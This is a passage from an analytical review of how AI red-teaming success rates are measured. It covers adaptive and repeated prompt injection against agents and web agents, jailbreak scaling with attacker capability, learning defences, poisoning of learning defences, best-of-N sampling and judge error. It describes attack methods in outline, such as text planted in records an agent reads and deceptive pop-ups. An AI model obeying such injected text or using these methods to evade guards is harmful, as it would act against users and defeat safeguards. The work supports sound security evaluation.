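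The benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, has the same difficulty. In 21 scenarios, a language model attacks an agent and changes its approach after each response. The agent starts each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. When the researchers counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. With 15 rounds, it was between 8.3% and 19.0%.

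Much of this increase might come from repetition rather than adaptation. An attack with an independent 1% chance of working would succeed at least once in 15 tries about 14% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing between tries. The attacker may also have used its first turn to explore, in which case the 0 to 1% understates how often it could have succeeded with only one attempt.

The benchmark does show why attackers benefit from choosing where to attack. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one of the 21 scenarios, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. An attacker targeting Opus who found that scenario would have little reason to try the others.

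Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, separated adaptation from repetition. Their agents use business software such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and the attacker plants text in the records that the agent reads. In 96 scenarios, they compared a single attack, the same attack repeated up to three times, and up to three attempts in which the attacker rewrote the text after each failure:

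| Attacker's method | Scenarios with a successful attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 53 of 96 | 55.2% |
| Same text, three attempts | 66 of 96 | 68.8% |
| Rewritten text, three attempts | 74 of 96 | 77.1% |

Repeating attacks added 13.6 percentage points to the success rate, and adapting them added another 8.3. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adaptation runs from −4 to +21 points, so adaptation might have made no difference. In Dingeto and Leeney's larger test of eight models, 64.8% of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt. They present their changing attacks as the benchmark's main advance, so they had no obvious reason to understate what adaptation achieves.

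But the first attempt was already good. A language model had written it for the particular scenario, using a description of the software and the user's request. The victim, Claude Haiku 4.5, had no defence for the attacker to get around. The researchers had also used Haiku to filter the scenarios, which they say makes the absolute success rates an upper bound. After three repetitions, only 30 scenarios remained in which adaptation could have improved the result. The experiment is good evidence that adaptation adds little when the opening attack is strong and the victim is weak, but much weaker evidence about a well-defended model.

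The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tested static attacks that used familiar disguises such as codes, ciphers and role-play. These succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each leading model, so they didn't fail for lack of repetition. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its request after a refusal. It usually succeeded within its first one or two revisions, and further revisions added little.

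### Web agents

The quality of the static attack also explains most of the results of a November 2026 test by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, reported in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They put ordinary-looking pop-ups on copies of ten websites. Each pop-up had a button that led to a fake sign-in page, a permission request or a harmful download. The attack succeeded if the agent typed something into the sign-in page, granted the permission or requested the file. One agent saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

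The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked, but not its weights, and had up to ten tries to revise each page. Zhang and colleagues then ran the chosen page three more times and counted only those runs. They also ran each static page three times, so extra attempts explain less of the difference here than in the AgentDojo tests.

| Defence | Agent | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots | Screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
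| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| ICD, which gives the agent examples of safe behaviour | Screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | Screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshots and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| WARD-2B, a classifier of web pages | Screenshots and page elements | 87.0% | 92.0% |

SnapGuard's low attack success rates in the static test were partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, and the plain borders of the test pages tended to trigger that check. SnapGuard had not detected the pop-ups as attacks, and it lost most of its advantage once the attacker could change the page's appearance and wording.

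Zhang and colleagues tested 21 combinations of defence and agent. In 16 of them, the static attack already succeeded at least 87% of the time, so adaptation could add at most 13 percentage points. Yet several of the same defences had cut the success rate of older pop-ups, which openly stated their malicious purpose, to nearly zero. Against those defences, switching to a better static attack raised the success rate far more than adapting that attack did.

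Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, after which the static attack never succeeded. But the retrained model raised false alarms on up to 76.7% of harmless pop-ups, compared with 1.1% before. They don't report testing it against an attacker who could adapt to it, so the 0% success rate is no better evidence of adaptive robustness than MetaSecAlign's 5%.

Some defences look for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal activity, which an attacker with the weights can also learn to disguise. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on one such detector, HiddenDetect. The prompts produced a harmful answer while escaping detection 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, two older open models. The paper's own detector, MTK, still caught 85% of the attacks tuned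 against it. That is more convincing than a good score against old attacks, but the same team designed both MTK and the attack, as was the case with Data Sentinel.

### The gap between attacker and target

If attack strength matters so much, attacks on a fixed model should succeed more often as attackers get better. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this by having language models attack one another. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests, using four published jailbreak methods and allowing up to 25 attempts per request. They first removed the attackers' safety training, because many would otherwise have refused to take part.

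They measured general capability by the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For each target, the attack success rate follows an S-shaped curve. It stays low when the attacker is much less capable than the target, rises steeply as the attacker's capability approaches the target's, and levels off near 100%.

Write *a* and *t* for the attacker's and target's exam scores as fractions, and *s* for the attack success rate. The capability gap is the difference between the two scores after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 1:

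gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

The curve is then a straight line on the same kind of scale:

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *k* × gap + *b*

Across most targets, the median values were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. For a target that scores 40% on the exam, this line predicts:

| Attacker's exam score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 60% | 65% |

A developer who tested this target with an equally capable attacker would report a success rate of about 31%. If a model scoring 60% became freely available, that rate would roughly double without any change to the target. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model. Earlier test results become less reliable as attackers' models improve, even if nobody discovers a new method of attack.

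The curve also implies that an attacker who stays the same will do worse against newer models. Panfilov and colleagues assign people an exam score of 89.8% and, on this basis, predict that human red-teaming will become much less effective. On the median line, a person with that score would succeed about 11% of the time against a model scoring 95%.

That forecast is the least well supported part of the work. An exam score is a doubtful measure of how well a person can manipulate a chatbot, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people reuse tricks across tasks in ways their four methods don't. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people collectively beat every challenge, including those with GPT-5 models.

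A target's capability doesn't fully determine how well it resists attacks, either. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training is the reason, although Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Special training might similarly make an attacker stronger than its exam score predicts, as in the reinforcement-learning attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers.

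The general pattern is better supported than the forecast. The curve, fitted only to the Qwen2.5 family of open models, came close to the measured success rates for leading closed models from Google and OpenAI. These models were all more capable than any of the attackers, so low success rates against them partly reflect the choice of attacker.

### What developers report

Some developers now publish success rates by type of task and number of attempts in the system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. VentureBeat summarised the prompt-injection results in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic:

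| Setting | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | – |
| Operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in one setting, but most persistent attacks succeeded in the other, even though the model was fixed. The figure from either setting alone would have been badly misleading.

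For the June 2026 models, Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for prompt injection against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker was adaptive and had 200 attempts at each scenario. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that worked, the attacker could still have succeeded at least once in a much larger share of scenarios. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, which shares an underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

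These rates describe earlier versions of the models. Anthropic announced new versions on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Low rates are weaker evidence than high ones

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on four models, each with no added defence and with seven different ones. Grouping the 32 combinations by how often the static template succeeded shows how well a static test predicts the result of an adaptive one:

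| Success rate of the static template | Combinations | Success rate of the search attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 47% to 89% |
| 1% to 6% | 7 | 61% to 99% |
| 15% to 35% | 13 | 82% to 100% |

Whenever the template worked at least 15% of the time, the search attack worked more than 80% of the time, so a fairly high static rate was a reliable sign of serious weakness. A static rate of zero was some evidence of resistance, since the systems with the three lowest adaptive rates all had one, but the search attack still beat even the best of them in nearly half the scenarios.

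A low attack success rate is better evidence of robustness when the attacker knew the defence, could make many attempts and was at least as capable as the attackers the system will face. An adaptive attacker's 0.41% success rate against Fable 5 is therefore more reassuring than a template attack's 0% against GPT-5 Mini.

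## Is a defender that keeps updating harder to exploit?

The chatbots in those tests stayed the same while people attacked them, but a company can change its chatbot once it notices an attack. These updates might make the chatbot much harder to exploit, or they might give attackers a new target in the process by which it learns. Game theory sets a limit on how much a good learner can lose. Experiments on real defences have had more mixed results, partly because few of them included an attacker who planned for the defender's learning.

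### How much a learner can lose

A learner's regret after *T* rounds is the total it would have won by always making the best single choice, minus the total it actually won. Suppose the game is zero-sum and worth *v* a round to the learner under perfect play. Taken together, the opponent's *T* moves amount to some mixture, and against any mixture at least one choice earns *v* or more a round on average. The best single choice in hindsight therefore earned at least *vT*, and the learner earned that amount less its regret *R*. Dividing by the number of rounds gives

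learner's average winnings ≥ *v* − *R*/*T*

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner's average loss beyond the game value shrinks towards zero.

A simple rule called Hedge achieves this in rock-paper-scissors. The learner gives each gesture a weight of 1. After every round, it multiplies each weight by *e*^(η*g*), where *g* is what that gesture would have earned and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. It then picks its next gesture at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. With *N* choices, payoffs between −1 and 1, and η set to √(2 ln *N* / *T*), the expected regret is at most

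√(2*T* ln *N*)

The game value is zero, so this is also the most the learner can expect to lose. The 40/30/30 player from earlier loses 0.1 units a round to constant paper:

| Rounds | Expected loss of the fixed 40/30/30 player | Most the learner can expect to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 15 |
| 220 | 22 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 148 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,482 |

The limit of 148 units holds against any opponent, even one who knows the rule and has seen every earlier round. If the opponent always played paper, the learner would soon play scissors almost every time and finish more than 9,900 units ahead.

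In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each gesture at random with equal probability would be even safer than learning, but learning is useful when nobody can compute an optimal strategy, as in Go or in defending a chatbot.

### What the guarantee needs

In a match of fewer than about 220 rounds, the guarantee allows the learner to lose more than the fixed player would. A learner needs time to find out what its opponent is doing, and an attacker who needs only one success may get it before then.

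The learner also needs to know what its other choices would have scored. In rock-paper-scissors, it can work this out from the opponent's gesture. A company that runs one filter doesn't automatically find out what another would have caught, and it learns nothing from an attack it never notices. If a player with three options sees only the result of the option it chose, a standard bound for 10,000 rounds rises from 148 units to about 513.

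With full feedback, the regret bound grows slowly with the number of options and is only about 526 units for a million of them. But the learner has to be able to list the options, and the guarantee is only relative to those on the list. If every filter a company has thought of misses a certain jailbreak, the company can have zero regret even though that jailbreak succeeds every time.

The losses must also be bearable. The bound grows in proportion to the largest amount at stake in a round, so it is of little use to a defender who could lose everything in the first one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) likewise think that quick repairs to chatbots may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can do great damage, and more useful if an attacker has to keep using the jailbroken model for a long time.

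### Steering and poisoning a learner

Some learning rules are far easier to exploit than a fixed strategy. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might always counter the gesture its opponent has used most often so far. An opponent who knows this can predict the player's next gesture and beat it every round, winning 10,000 units in total. The Hedge algorithm avoids this by choosing at random and changing its probabilities gradually.

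An opponent can still try to exploit Hedge by getting it to favour one move and then switching to the move that beats it. Suppose the opponent plays paper for 5,000 rounds, until the learner almost always plays scissors, and then switches to rock. Because of those earlier rounds, the learner loses about 2,500 times before it changes to paper. The opponent wins about 2,500 units after the switch, but it lost about 5,000 before it.

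The opponent would gain overall if it lost nothing in the first 5,000 rounds. This is a realistic worry outside zero-sum games. Someone who wants to mislead a chatbot's defences can send thousands of decoy requests for very little money. Similarly, the adversary that steered people and simulated learners towards one of two squares lost nothing by giving them rewards.

An attacker can corrupt learning more directly through poisoning, which means inserting misleading examples into the data the defender learns from. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* mentions an attack in which poisoned data caused a detector trained jointly by many devices to classify certain malicious traffic as harmless. Poisoned training data can also harm a fixed model, but a model that keeps updating gives the attacker a new opportunity each time.

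### Libratus's overnight repairs

The conditions for learning were unusually good in Libratus's poker match against four professionals in January 2017. The professionals played about 6,000 hands a day against it for 20 days. Its makers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, could see every bet, and they lost only points in the match on a bad day.

Libratus's stored strategy covered a limited set of bet sizes. Full Cards, a program whose strategy included only two bet sizes, had lost heavily to unusual bets, and the professionals looked for similar gaps in Libratus. Each night, a program ranked the gaps they had found, and a supercomputer calculated proper responses to the three or so most important. Libratus won the match by 147 mbb/h.

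The professionals had little opportunity to influence this process. The repairs brought Libratus closer to optimal play instead of tuning it to its opponents' habits, so the professionals could not turn a repair into a weakness by changing how they played. At worst, they could have wasted a night's computing on a bet they didn't plan to use again.

It is hard to say how much the repairs contributed, because no unrepaired copy of Libratus played the same opponents. Libratus also calculated new strategies during each hand, much as DeepStack did, and DeepStack beat professionals without overnight repairs.

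### Image classifiers that adapt to each picture

Some defences for image classifiers adapt much faster than Libratus, by changing the image or the model whenever a new input arrives. Their designers hoped that an attacker would struggle to fool a model that did not exist until after the attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues retested nine of these defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), and Chen, Wu and colleagues tested several others in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021).

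The table gives the share of attacked pictures that each system still classified correctly. The pictures are small photographs from a standard set called CIFAR-10, and the attacker could change each brightness value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The last column is for the same kind of model without the adaptation:

| Defence | Retested by | Original claim or less tailored attack | Attack designed for the defence | Static model |
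|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generative model cleans the picture | Croce and colleagues | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| A self-supervised model cleans the picture | Croce and colleagues | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| SODEF, which adds a layer meant to settle into a stable state | Croce and colleagues | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Other images help to clean the picture | Croce and colleagues | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
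| RMC, which retrains on stored examples similar to the picture | Chen and colleagues | 77.9% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| DENT, which adjusts the model to make its answers more confident | Chen and colleagues | 78.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| Full retraining with fresh randomness | Chen and colleagues | 72.1% | 54.1% | 45.3% |

Croce and colleagues tested nine defences and found that most of the claimed benefit disappeared. Four of the nine made an already robust model slightly worse, by 1 to 5.5 percentage points. The defences also took 2 to 518 times as long as the underlying model to classify a picture.

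One of the original tests was flawed because most of its pictures contained no attack. SODEF's designers had used attack software to alter pictures to fool the static model, then shown the results to SODEF. When the software could not fool the static model, it returned the picture unaltered.

Chen and colleagues used a more general method against defences that learn from the pictures they are about to classify. The attacker alters a batch of pictures and runs the defence's own training procedure on them to get an updated model. The attacker then looks for new alterations that fool this model and all the earlier ones, and repeats the process. After several rounds, the attacker sends the most damaging batch to the real defence.

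The attacker never sees the model that the real defence will produce, but has a copy of the procedure that produces it. DENT is still a fixed model in the sense that its rule for turning a batch into predictions never changes. It starts every batch from the same weights and discards its updates afterwards.

Attacking only the latest simulated model would have made one defence, DANN, look fairly robust. It classified 54% of pictures correctly under that attack, but only 5.5% when the attacker targeted all the models so far.

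DENT was even weaker when the attacker could collect many pictures and choose the order to send them in, because the attacker could then control which pictures the defence learned from in each batch. Chen and colleagues broke it completely this way. Earlier evaluations had assumed that the pictures would arrive in their natural order.

The exception was full retraining, where the defender trains a new model from scratch on each batch, using random choices made after the attacker has moved. The attacker can copy the procedure but not those choices. Chen and colleagues trained ten such models and altered the pictures to fool them as a group, but the alterations transferred only partly to an eleventh. Accuracy under attack was about 9 percentage points higher than the static model's, and about 8 points higher on a set of handwritten digits.

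Of these defences, this one provides the best evidence that changing a model can itself protect it, although a stronger attack might reduce the benefit. But it requires a new round of adversarial training for every batch, which few companies could afford for a large model.

### Retraining intrusion detectors every day

Retraining once a day is more practical. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* describes an experiment with three detectors that classify network traffic as malicious or harmless. The researchers retrained each one daily on a mixture of old and new traffic that contained no attacks designed to fool it.

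The researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector on the first day. Attacks launched that day greatly reduced the accuracy of all three detectors. Attacks using the same knowledge left all of the next day's versions more than 90% accurate, and the result was similar a day later.

The result shows that this kind of attack can go out of date quickly. But the retrained detectors weren't necessarily harder to exploit, because the researchers did not let the attacker study the new version and prepare another attack. An attacker who could do so within a day might have been as successful as before. The researchers consider this difficult in practice, since outsiders rarely see an intrusion detector's output.

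Routine updates helped KataGo much less. It kept losing to one ring adversary until its developers trained it on that adversary's positions. The type of attack probably explains the difference. Small changes calculated from a model's gradients depend on its exact weights, which retraining alters, while a ring attack exploits a conceptual error that can carry over from one version of KataGo to the next. The researchers who retrained the detectors also warn that an update can create new mistakes on inputs the old model handled correctly.

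### Learning from a few jailbreaks

Peng and colleagues proposed in November 2024 that developers of language models put more effort into repairing defences quickly, since nobody had found a defence that stopped every jailbreak. They tested this with six jailbreak strategies, including writing the request in code and approaching a forbidden subject gradually over several messages.

The defence was a separate model, called a guard, that inspected each request before it reached the chatbot. After observing a successful jailbreak, the researchers asked a language model to write imitations of it for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 per strategy. They then trained the guard on the imitations together with ordinary requests.

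One observed example of each strategy was enough to cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. For variants the guard had not seen, the success rate fell by 93.6%. For example, the guard might learn from requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and then face requests in Morse code. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

The imitations made the guard considerably more effective. Attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average when it trained only on the observed jailbreaks, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set. The researchers also had a language model write text-matching rules to block the jailbreaks. The rules worked well against the original strategies but much less well against variants.

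These are impressive results for so few examples, but the researchers chose the variants in advance, and no attacker studied the repaired guard for a way past it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the technique might design attacks around it, and they leave this to later research. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, so the tests do not cover attacks that nobody detects.

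### A defence that keeps notes

*Self-Evolving Defense* tests SED, a system that keeps learning while attackers try new wording. After each conversation or task, a language model judges whether the system did something harmful. If so, SED stores a record of the failure and writes a general rule about what to check next time. It groups related rules and adds the most relevant ones to the model's instructions for later requests, without changing the model's weights.

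The researchers compared SED with four static defences. They used two automated attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which revise their prompts after seeing the system's replies:

| Model | Attack | No defence | Best static defence | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
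| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

SED had the lowest attack success rate in every row. Its lead was very large on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the easiest model to attack, but under two percentage points in two of the other tests.

Attacks on SED also took more effort. In a run of 100 harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 without a defence, usually within about three rounds of revision. Against SED it succeeded on only 10, and half of those took more than 11 rounds. Many of the successes against SED came early in the run, when it had few or no rules. A defender that learns would be expected to fail most often at the start, and here those early failures produced harmful answers.

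The researchers also ran X-Teaming against GLM-5.2 with two copies of SED, one of which stopped learning after the first 100 requests. Over the whole run, the attack succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the fixed copy and 9.4% with the copy that kept learning. Rules from the first 100 requests therefore produced 10 of the 14 percentage points of improvement. This comparison somewhat understates the value of continued learning, because both copies were the same for the first 100 requests. Even so, a fixed defence with recent, relevant experience achieved most of the reduction in attack success that the updating one did.

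Continued learning slightly lowered the model's performance on harmless tasks. It scored 66.9% without any rules, 64.7% with a fixed set and 63.1% when SED kept adding rules. Some tasks had a legitimate goal but included a suspicious step, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked these as harmful, and SED wrote rules that blocked similar legitimate tasks. An attacker could presumably cause this kind of blocking on purpose.

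The tests do not show how SED would cope with an attacker who sets out to teach it the wrong lessons. *Self-Evolving Defense* notes that other researchers have compromised learning agents by planting false experiences in their memory, but it tests SED only against published attacks, and neither AutoDAN-Turbo nor X-Teaming was built to mislead a learning defence. The low success rates are therefore better evidence of how SED handles attackers who keep rewording requests.

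### Training the attacker and defender together

A developer can also let a defender learn from an adapting attacker before releasing it. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, trained a group of attackers to rewrite harmful requests and a group of guards to block them. The two sides took turns, and each trained against frozen copies of the other. At the end, the researchers tested the final attacker against several guards, all of them fixed during the test:

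| Guard | Success rate of the final attacker |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, a published guard that took no part in the training | 27.8% |
| Guard trained against an attacker that did not change | 18.6% |
| Co-trained guard, a quarter of the way through training | 38.2% |
| Co-trained guard, halfway through | 31.5% |
| Co-trained guard, final version | 9.3% |

The final guard had an advantage over WildGuard because it had trained against earlier versions of the same attacker. The comparison with the guard in the second row is fairer because both guards learned from an attacker. The attack success rate was half as high for the final guard, whose attacker had kept changing. The final guard also remained robust to earlier versions of the attacker, which succeeded only 5.1% and 6.4% of the time.

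The attacker also improved during training. Its success rate against WildGuard, which it never trained against, rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. Training a strong defender this way therefore also produces a stronger attacker, which might be useful against other people's systems.

Pahwa and colleagues ran the same kind of contest over code, where the attacker hid security flaws in working software and the defender looked for them. The attacker's success rate against the current defender stayed at around 14% throughout, although both sides were improving. Against the defender's original version, the attacker's success rate rose from 19% to 37%, and the defender became much better at catching the original attacker. Researchers therefore need some fixed opponents to measure progress when both sides update.

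The 9.3% figure does not estimate how the guard would fare against new attackers, because the researchers do not report freezing the final guard and training a fresh attacker against it. That test matters because, over nine rounds of repair, KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and then lost to the next one.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found much less benefit from updating. An attacking model trained for 24 rounds against a small chatbot. In one run, the chatbot trained on successful attacks after every second round, and in another it never changed.

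In both runs, an attack succeeded more often if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded. The advantage was 13.3 percentage points with the updating chatbot and 13.5 points with the fixed one. If the updates had taught the chatbot to resist attacks that had just worked, this advantage would probably have shrunk right after an update. But it was 14.1 points right after updates and 12.7 points at other times. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +5.3 points, so a small reduction is possible but a large one is unlikely.

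Updating did not clearly lower the overall success rate either. In the last four rounds, between 57% and 65% of attacks beat the updating chatbot, compared with 51% to 67% for the fixed one. The updating chatbot had learned its training examples almost perfectly, always favouring the safe answer more than the original model did, but new attacks still succeeded. The attacker that had faced the updating chatbot was also more successful against the original chatbot, at 84% compared with 67%. There was only one run of each kind, so that difference could be due to chance.

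Updating seemed to slow the attacker's search for a dependable method. After 12 rounds, attacks on the fixed chatbot had lost about half their variety, while those on the updating chatbot had lost only about a tenth. By round 24, both attackers had settled on a narrow set of prompts. Some of the early difference may be due to chance, because the two runs had diverged before the first update.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they trained the defender for different amounts of time. Tava gave the chatbot about 12 small training steps per update, and stresses that more training might have a different effect. The guards in *Peer Pressure* trained for 1,000 rounds, and halfway through, their defence still failed against nearly a third of the final attacker's prompts. A developer who makes a few small updates may get little protection from them, even if each update works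 on the examples it contains.

### Defenders that respond during an attack

All these language-model defences learn between attacks or between stages of training. In computer security, a defender can also act while an intruder is still inside the network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated networks, where one AI agent tried to break in while another repaired weaknesses, watched for intruders and responded to them.

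Depending on the network, the attacker succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without a defender and 0% to 55% of the time with one. These are large reductions, but several of the researchers work for companies that sell such tools, and the comparison was with undefended networks. The defending agent also began by fixing known weaknesses, which could have helped on its own, so the tests don't show how much of the benefit came from responding to the attacker.

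Responding quickly did not always stop the attacker. On a simulated company network, a smaller defending model detected the intruder ten times faster than a leading model. It then failed to replace the network's passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

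## Do laboratory success rates predict attacks on deployed systems?

The success rate of attacks on a deployed system can differ from the rate measured in the laboratory, because real attackers choose which weakness to use, can often try again, and may have to get past safeguards that the test left out. The judge that counted the laboratory successes may also have made mistakes. A measured rate of 5% therefore doesn't imply that about one real attack in twenty will succeed.

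### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

This gives the earlier figure of 63% for 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success each. After 1,000 such attempts, the chance of at least one success is more than 99.99%.

The formula can badly mislead a tester who knows only the average success rate over many tasks. An average of 1% might mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of success on every task, or that attacks always succeed on one task in a hundred and never on the others. After 100 attempts per task, at least one attack would have succeeded on about 63% of tasks in the first case and still only 1% in the second.

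Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success vary from one harmful request to another. They assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves for values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After many attempts, the success rate is then about

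1 − *C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* depends on α and β. A small α means that the model almost never answers many of the requests, so the rate climbs slowly. In one simulation they set α to 0.4 and β to 4, which makes the average chance 9.1% per attempt. With those values, their model gives much lower rates than the simple formula:

| Attempts per request | Every request has the same 9.1% chance | Chances vary between requests |
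|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |

With real models, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM did better on the first attempt than one that makes small random changes to the text, but the second attack was ahead by the fifteenth.

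This model still treats repeated attempts at the same request as independent, but they often aren't. An attacker's chances improve if they learn from each refusal and fall if their account comes under suspicion. Sending the same prompt again achieves almost nothing if the target model always gives its most likely answer.

Most chatbots vary their answers, though, so even an unskilled attacker can benefit from asking again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 openly harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. They counted the requests that produced a harmful response, first using each model's most likely answer and then 10,000 randomly sampled ones:

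| Model | Most likely answer only | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer must vary widely from request to request. In 10,000 samples per request, it gave no harmful answer to 73% of the requests. If the chance had been 1% for every request, each would almost certainly have produced at least one.

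### Comparing two rates

One attack can look far better than another because it gets more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG, the automated search for short strings of text. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the study counted only one answer per request for GCG.

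An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent answers, so the two figures don't show which method is better. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG 392 attempts, using the strings it produces during its search.

They then tested repetition without any jailbreak by sending 160 unaltered prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study with the same prompts and model, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's success may have come from repetition. Both figures also exaggerate the danger, because the prompts include requests for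 tips on dating apps.

### Mistakes by the judge

Suppose an attack really succeeds in a share *s* of cases. A judge that recognises a share *t* of the successes, and mistakes a share *f* of the failures for successes, will on average report a rate of

*t* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems against which half of all attacks succeed, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. For the first system, the judge counts 90% of the successful attacks as successes, but also 30% of the failed ones, so it reports a success rate of 60%. For the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so it reports 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it.

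Real judges make different mistakes about different models. In one jailbreak study, the judges often mistook safe responses from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones but rarely made this error with other models.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters in Garak, a popular program that sends prepared attacks to a model and counts the successes. Most of Garak's own judges look for fixed words or patterns. The researchers also had a language model judge the answers from three models. The two kinds of judge disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, on more than half in six of them, and on 97% in the worst category.

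Erez and colleagues used another language model to estimate which judge was right. It agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of a sample of 200 answers. By this standard, Garak's judges were correct 72% of the time in the 22 categories, while the language model they were compared with was correct 89% of the time. Garak's judges were more accurate in four categories, so replacing them all would have made some results less accurate. Uncertainty about the judge was as large as 33 percentage points in either direction.

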